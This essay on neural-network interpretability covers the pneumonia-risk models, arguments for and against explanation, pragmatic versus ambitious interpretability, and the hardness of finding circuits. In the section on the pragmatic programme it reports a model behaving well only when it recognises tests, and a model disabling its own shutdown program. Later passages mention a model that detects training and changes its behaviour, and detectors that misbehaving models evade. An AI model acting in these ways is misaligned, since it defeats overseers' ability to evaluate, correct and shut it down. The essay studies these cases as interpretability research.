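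Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, using records of 14,199 patients with 46 facts about each. It calculates a risk score of the form

β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β is a constant, each x is a fact about the patient, each fᵢ is a curve that someone can plot, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts. The model used only ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same records. Besides the asthma pattern, it had learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or better care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes the belief that the networks of the 1990s had learned such things about chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody noticed at the time, because the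 program that produced readable rules had no rules about them. This is an inference from the data, but it suggests that the researchers were right to worry about what else the networks had learned.

### Testing the premises

Whether the first premise is true depends on what people use a network for. Someone can test the addition network on all 12,769 possible pairs, but even if all 46 facts about a pneumonia patient had yes-or-no answers, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients. The same model can also be safe for one user and dangerous for another. Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will do with their usual care, whereas a doctor who follows the model changes that care.

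The pneumonia case supports the second premise. Caruana and colleagues held back 4,352 patients for testing, but the asthmatic patients among them came from the same records as the training data, so a model with the dangerous rule could still score well. Letting a program decide who went home would have been a better test, but it could have killed people. Explanations are especially valuable when the relevant test is this dangerous.

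Still, the premise is vague, because every new patient resembles earlier patients in some ways and differs in others. Deciding which differences matter may take knowledge of medicine rather than of the network. The premise is also too strict if it means that forecasting outside the tested range always requires an explanation. Engineers use scaling laws to forecast the loss of networks larger than any they have trained, although researchers disagree about why the laws hold.

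The third premise is only partly right. The weights in a logistic regression show exactly how the model uses asthma, which was enough to reveal a suspicious rule, but they don't show the role of intensive care. People had to know how hospitals treated asthmatic patients to explain the rule and to see that it would fail if those patients stayed at home.

Heart rate is a better example of what people can learn by reading a model. Caruana and colleagues thought the curve for heart rate looked odd because it was nearly flat from 40 to 120. They checked the records and found no rates in that range. Apparently, whoever entered the data had recorded every normal rate as 0. If a hospital entered a normal rate as 72, the model would therefore receive a number unlike any in its training data, and a good test score would not have revealed this problem.

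An explanation can also leave out a condition on which a regularity depends. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes how Adrian Thompson used software in 1996 to search for an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. The winning circuit worked almost perfectly. Several of its components were not connected to the rest, yet it stopped working properly without them. Thompson found that they affected their neighbours through slight electromagnetic interference. When he copied the layout to other components or changed the temperature, the circuit failed. Nobody could have predicted these failures from a correct wiring diagram, because it leaves out the interference.

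People can also find dangerous rules without reading a model. In the pneumonia project, someone could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record and checked whether the network's risk estimate fell. A modern computer could easily do this for all 46 facts, and even for all 1,035 pairs, but there are 15,180 sets of three. Such tests also show only how the estimate changes, so someone still has to recognise that a change is wrong, as doctors did with asthma.

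In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that a medical model's opacity is a problem insofar as it may make it harder to get the model to work in new settings or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. This seems a better conclusion than the general claim that people need explanations. If testing can serve both purposes for a particular model, the argument from untested conditions gives no further reason to explain that model.

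### Reasons without workings

In her 2020 paper "Against Interpretability", the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people mistake one possible solution for the problem. They usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and there are often other ways to achieve those. For example, one can check whether a lender's network discriminates by comparing its decisions about similar applicants from different groups. Krishnan also thought the word "interpretability" had no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Her argument works well for dangers that people can name. It is harder to see what would replace interpretability for the 1990s researchers, who rejected their networks because of dangers they couldn't name.

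The computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested in 2015 that researchers with enormous datasets could "place faith in empirical success", as Nautilus reports. He pointed out that one purpose of machine learning is to use more features than any person could consciously consider. Requiring that people be able to follow a model might therefore make it worse. The readable pneumonia model shows that this isn't inevitable, but it used only 46 facts, and a photograph can contain millions of pixels.

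In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that don't trace a network's computation but help people judge whether a decision was justified. People already explain their own decisions in terms of beliefs and desires. A judge may have given a lenient sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was remorseful, and people can assess that reason without knowing what happened in her brain cells.

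Zerilli bases his view on Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. One can predict many of a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, which is far easier than working through its electronics. Zerilli argues that an explanation of a network's decision is often good enough if it has roughly this form and tracks what the system does, even if it is incomplete or unfaithful to the computation.

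Zerilli also recalls David Marr's 1977 distinction between two kinds of phenomena. Some can be explained by analysing the task systematically. Others come from many processes acting at once, whose interaction, Marr wrote, "is its own simplest description". If a network is of the second kind, no explanation of it can be both complete and short. Zerilli puts humans in the same class as the most complex networks, so anyone who rejects his kind of explanation for networks has to say why it is acceptable for human judges.

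Zerilli's kind of explanation would have been useful in the pneumonia project. The explanation "The network recommends sending this patient home because it takes asthma to be a sign of low risk" leaves out the weights, but any doctor could see the mistake. It is harder to know whether the explanation is true of the network. An explanation might fit a network's decisions about thousands of patients and then fail for a new kind of patient, so the argument from untested conditions applies to explanations too. We have long experience of how the reasons people give, including judges, relate to what they do next, but much less experience with networks. Zerilli sets aside other purposes, such as controlling and improving systems, and accepts that people sometimes need deeper explanations.

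### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, researchers who had spent years trying to reverse engineer networks argued for more modest aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team no longer focuses on complete reverse engineering and now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for problems with future ones. Nanda, who had earlier led the study that found rotations in the addition network, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

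The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests from the model's internal activity. A steering vector is a pattern of activity that researchers can add or subtract to change a model's behaviour. After the subtraction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from comparing the model's activity on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind adds that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

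This is a strong example against relying on a good record, since the 0% was measured under conditions that differed importantly from ordinary use. It also shows that a partial explanation can be valuable. "The model behaves well because it recognises the test" explains why a regularity holds, and we can use it to predict when the regularity will stop.

However, several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without bringing out the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind also says that ruling out side effects of the steering is a core difficulty in such work. So unless we know more about what the vector changed, it is hard to know how closely the 8% matches the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

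Google DeepMind also compared readable descriptions with plain prediction more directly. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activity to predict something, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Researchers can train a probe on the raw activity or on a few sparse autoencoder features, which people can read more easily. The team had expected probes trained on these features to hold up better on inputs unlike those in training, but they mostly didn't.

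This result counts against the idea that a classifier will be more robust just because people can read it. It is weaker evidence against explanation, because a short list of features that predict harmful prompts may leave out how the network uses those features. The asthma rule was readable too, and it would have failed as soon as the hospital changed its treatment. A fairer test of the third premise would be to explain how a small network produces some behaviour, train a probe to predict the same behaviour, and compare how well each forecasts where the behaviour breaks down.

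The team has also explained behaviour without looking inside a model. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the program that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied.

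This explanation isn't mechanistic by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, but it correctly predicted the effect of a change, as Woodward's account requires. The pragmatic programme therefore doesn't replace explanation with prediction. Google DeepMind says a project aimed at understanding can use any falsifiable prediction of its hypothesis as its proxy task. The team mainly doubts that researchers need deep and complete explanations, and that explanations deserve credit before passing such tests.

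The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the two standards don't coexist. Methods that look inside a network require more resources than methods that don't, so if people compare them only by results, work will survive for scoring well rather than for producing understanding. The post also criticises tools that describe a network's activity in ordinary words, because they can describe thoughts that the network never had. But understanding has sometimes had practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* reports that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model.

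### The ambitious programme

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares shallow methods to fixing a broken program by switching settings until it runs. The fix may last, but nobody knows what would undo it. He argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or they will at least get some warning before it fails.

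He also compares deep understanding to a debugger, a tool that shows a program's internal state as it runs. Programmers without one often print a few values at a time, and may be misled by them. He thinks understanding the mechanism matters most when several hypotheses fit a model's behaviour, as when a model might be hiding its aims.

Gao compares two sets of circuits in language models as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers studied how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the rest of each layer. Gao's team has since found circuits for behaviours of similar complexity that contain only about half a dozen channels and units. When the team replaced the activity of everything outside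 a circuit with its average over all the training data, the circuit still performed its task.

Gao concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models with very few connections, while the earlier researchers studied an ordinary existing model. The small circuits therefore show that people can build networks that are easier to explain, but not that existing networks contain equally simple circuits. Gao guesses that the method could be extended to existing models. He also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have thought of. He takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to measure progress, though a sceptic could reasonably conclude that full understanding is very far off.

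A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible. A model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. Researchers could settle for well-supported answers, but the commenter says it is then unclear why anyone should call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. Good support is also hard to get, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate.

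Another commenter thinks the pragmatic programme can ultimately achieve less than one that seeks a deeper understanding of mechanisms. Training a model to satisfy a simple detector of bad behaviour may produce one that behaves badly in ways the detector misses. Methods based on a deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and might let developers correct the problem at its source. This is plausible, but such methods don't yet exist for large models.

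The ambitious programme continued into 2026, but some very small models remained unexplained. "AlgZoo", a post from that January, described uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the addition network.

### Whether people have to understand the explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation of a network depends on who wants it, because people start with different concepts and have different purposes. Someone who needs to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

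The argument from untested conditions requires people to understand at least the parts of an explanation that bear on what they want from the network, though perhaps not all of it. If a program could use the explanation to work out that a network would fail after a change in hospital policy, the hospital would still get its warning. But somebody would have to tell the program to consider that change, and to count sending asthmatic patients home as a failure.

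Mechanistic interpretability requires more than this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call its central assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise. They argue that the field can't succeed unless the principle is true, but that doesn't show that it is true.

The strong version of the principle is that people can understand every algorithm that any generalising network learns. A single incomprehensible network would refute it. The weak version is that people can understand some of these algorithms, or the parts that matter for some purpose, perhaps with new concepts and a lot of help. The addition network supports the weak version but barely supports the strong one, since researchers chose it partly because it was small.

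Alien concepts, which a network uses but people lack, are the main threat to the principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to humans. For instance, a network that reads X-rays might respond to a combination of textures that no doctor has named. If doctors could learn to recognise it from examples, they could name it and use it in explanations. Ayonrinde has proposed methods for teaching people such concepts.

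The difficult case is a concept that depends on thousands of details at once and has no shorter description. Doctors could still name it, but the name wouldn't help them predict when the network would apply it. Whether networks use many concepts like this is an empirical question. Failing to recognise a concept doesn't show that nobody could learn it.

People may also learn something useful about a network they can't understand in detail. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that future AI systems may be computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense, so studying their internal details won't yield reliable forecasts. A commenter replies that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The commenter also imagines finding a part of a model that checks whether the model is still in training and changes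 much of the model's behavior. Knowing about that part would be a good reason to distrust the model's record, even if nobody could predict the model's next sentence.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even an explanation that people could understand might be too hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, study the search for a circuit that can do a network's job by itself. They define a circuit as a set of a network's units together with the connections among them, and consider two questions:

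- Does the network contain a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input?
- Does it contain such a circuit that gives the same output on every possible input?

They prove that both questions are NP-hard. A fast (polynomial-time) method for answering either one in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

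One of their proofs starts from the puzzle of deciding, from a list of who knows whom at a party, whether there is a group of k guests who all know each other. The proof turns any such list into a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair of guests who know each other, and two more. The weights are set so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 units (12 for a group of four) exactly when such a group exists. Anyone who could quickly find small circuits in every network could therefore quickly solve every version of the party puzzle, which is NP-hard.

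Trying every possible circuit is infeasible even for small networks, because there are about 6 × 10²³ ways to choose just 12 units from 512. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, if another widely believed conjecture is true, limiting the search to small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty.

Accepting a slightly larger circuit than necessary doesn't help either. Under the same kinds of assumption, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within, say, ten units of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. These results don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

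The theorems are about the worst case, and their proofs use networks whose weights Adolfi and colleagues chose to encode hard puzzles. Networks trained on ordinary data are a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and finding circuits in them could be much easier. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is also NP-hard in general. But the theorems don't show that finding circuits in trained networks is easy, and a network trained to solve hard puzzles might resemble the ones in the proofs.

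Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit, or one that matches the network on every possible input. Nanda and colleagues found the rotations in the addition network by noticing that its activity was periodic, not by searching through sets of units. If the smallest circuit had 12 units, researchers would have much less to study than the whole network, but they would still have to work out what those units did before they had an explanation.

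Adolfi and colleagues conclude that workable methods will have to rely on extra knowledge about a problem or on restrictions on how networks are built. Gao's team restricts how networks are built by training models with few connections. The theorems refute the idea that reverse engineering must be feasible because researchers can see and change everything in a network. They also mean that no fast search can be guaranteed to find a small circuit whenever one exists, so a circuit may exist even if the search fails to find it.
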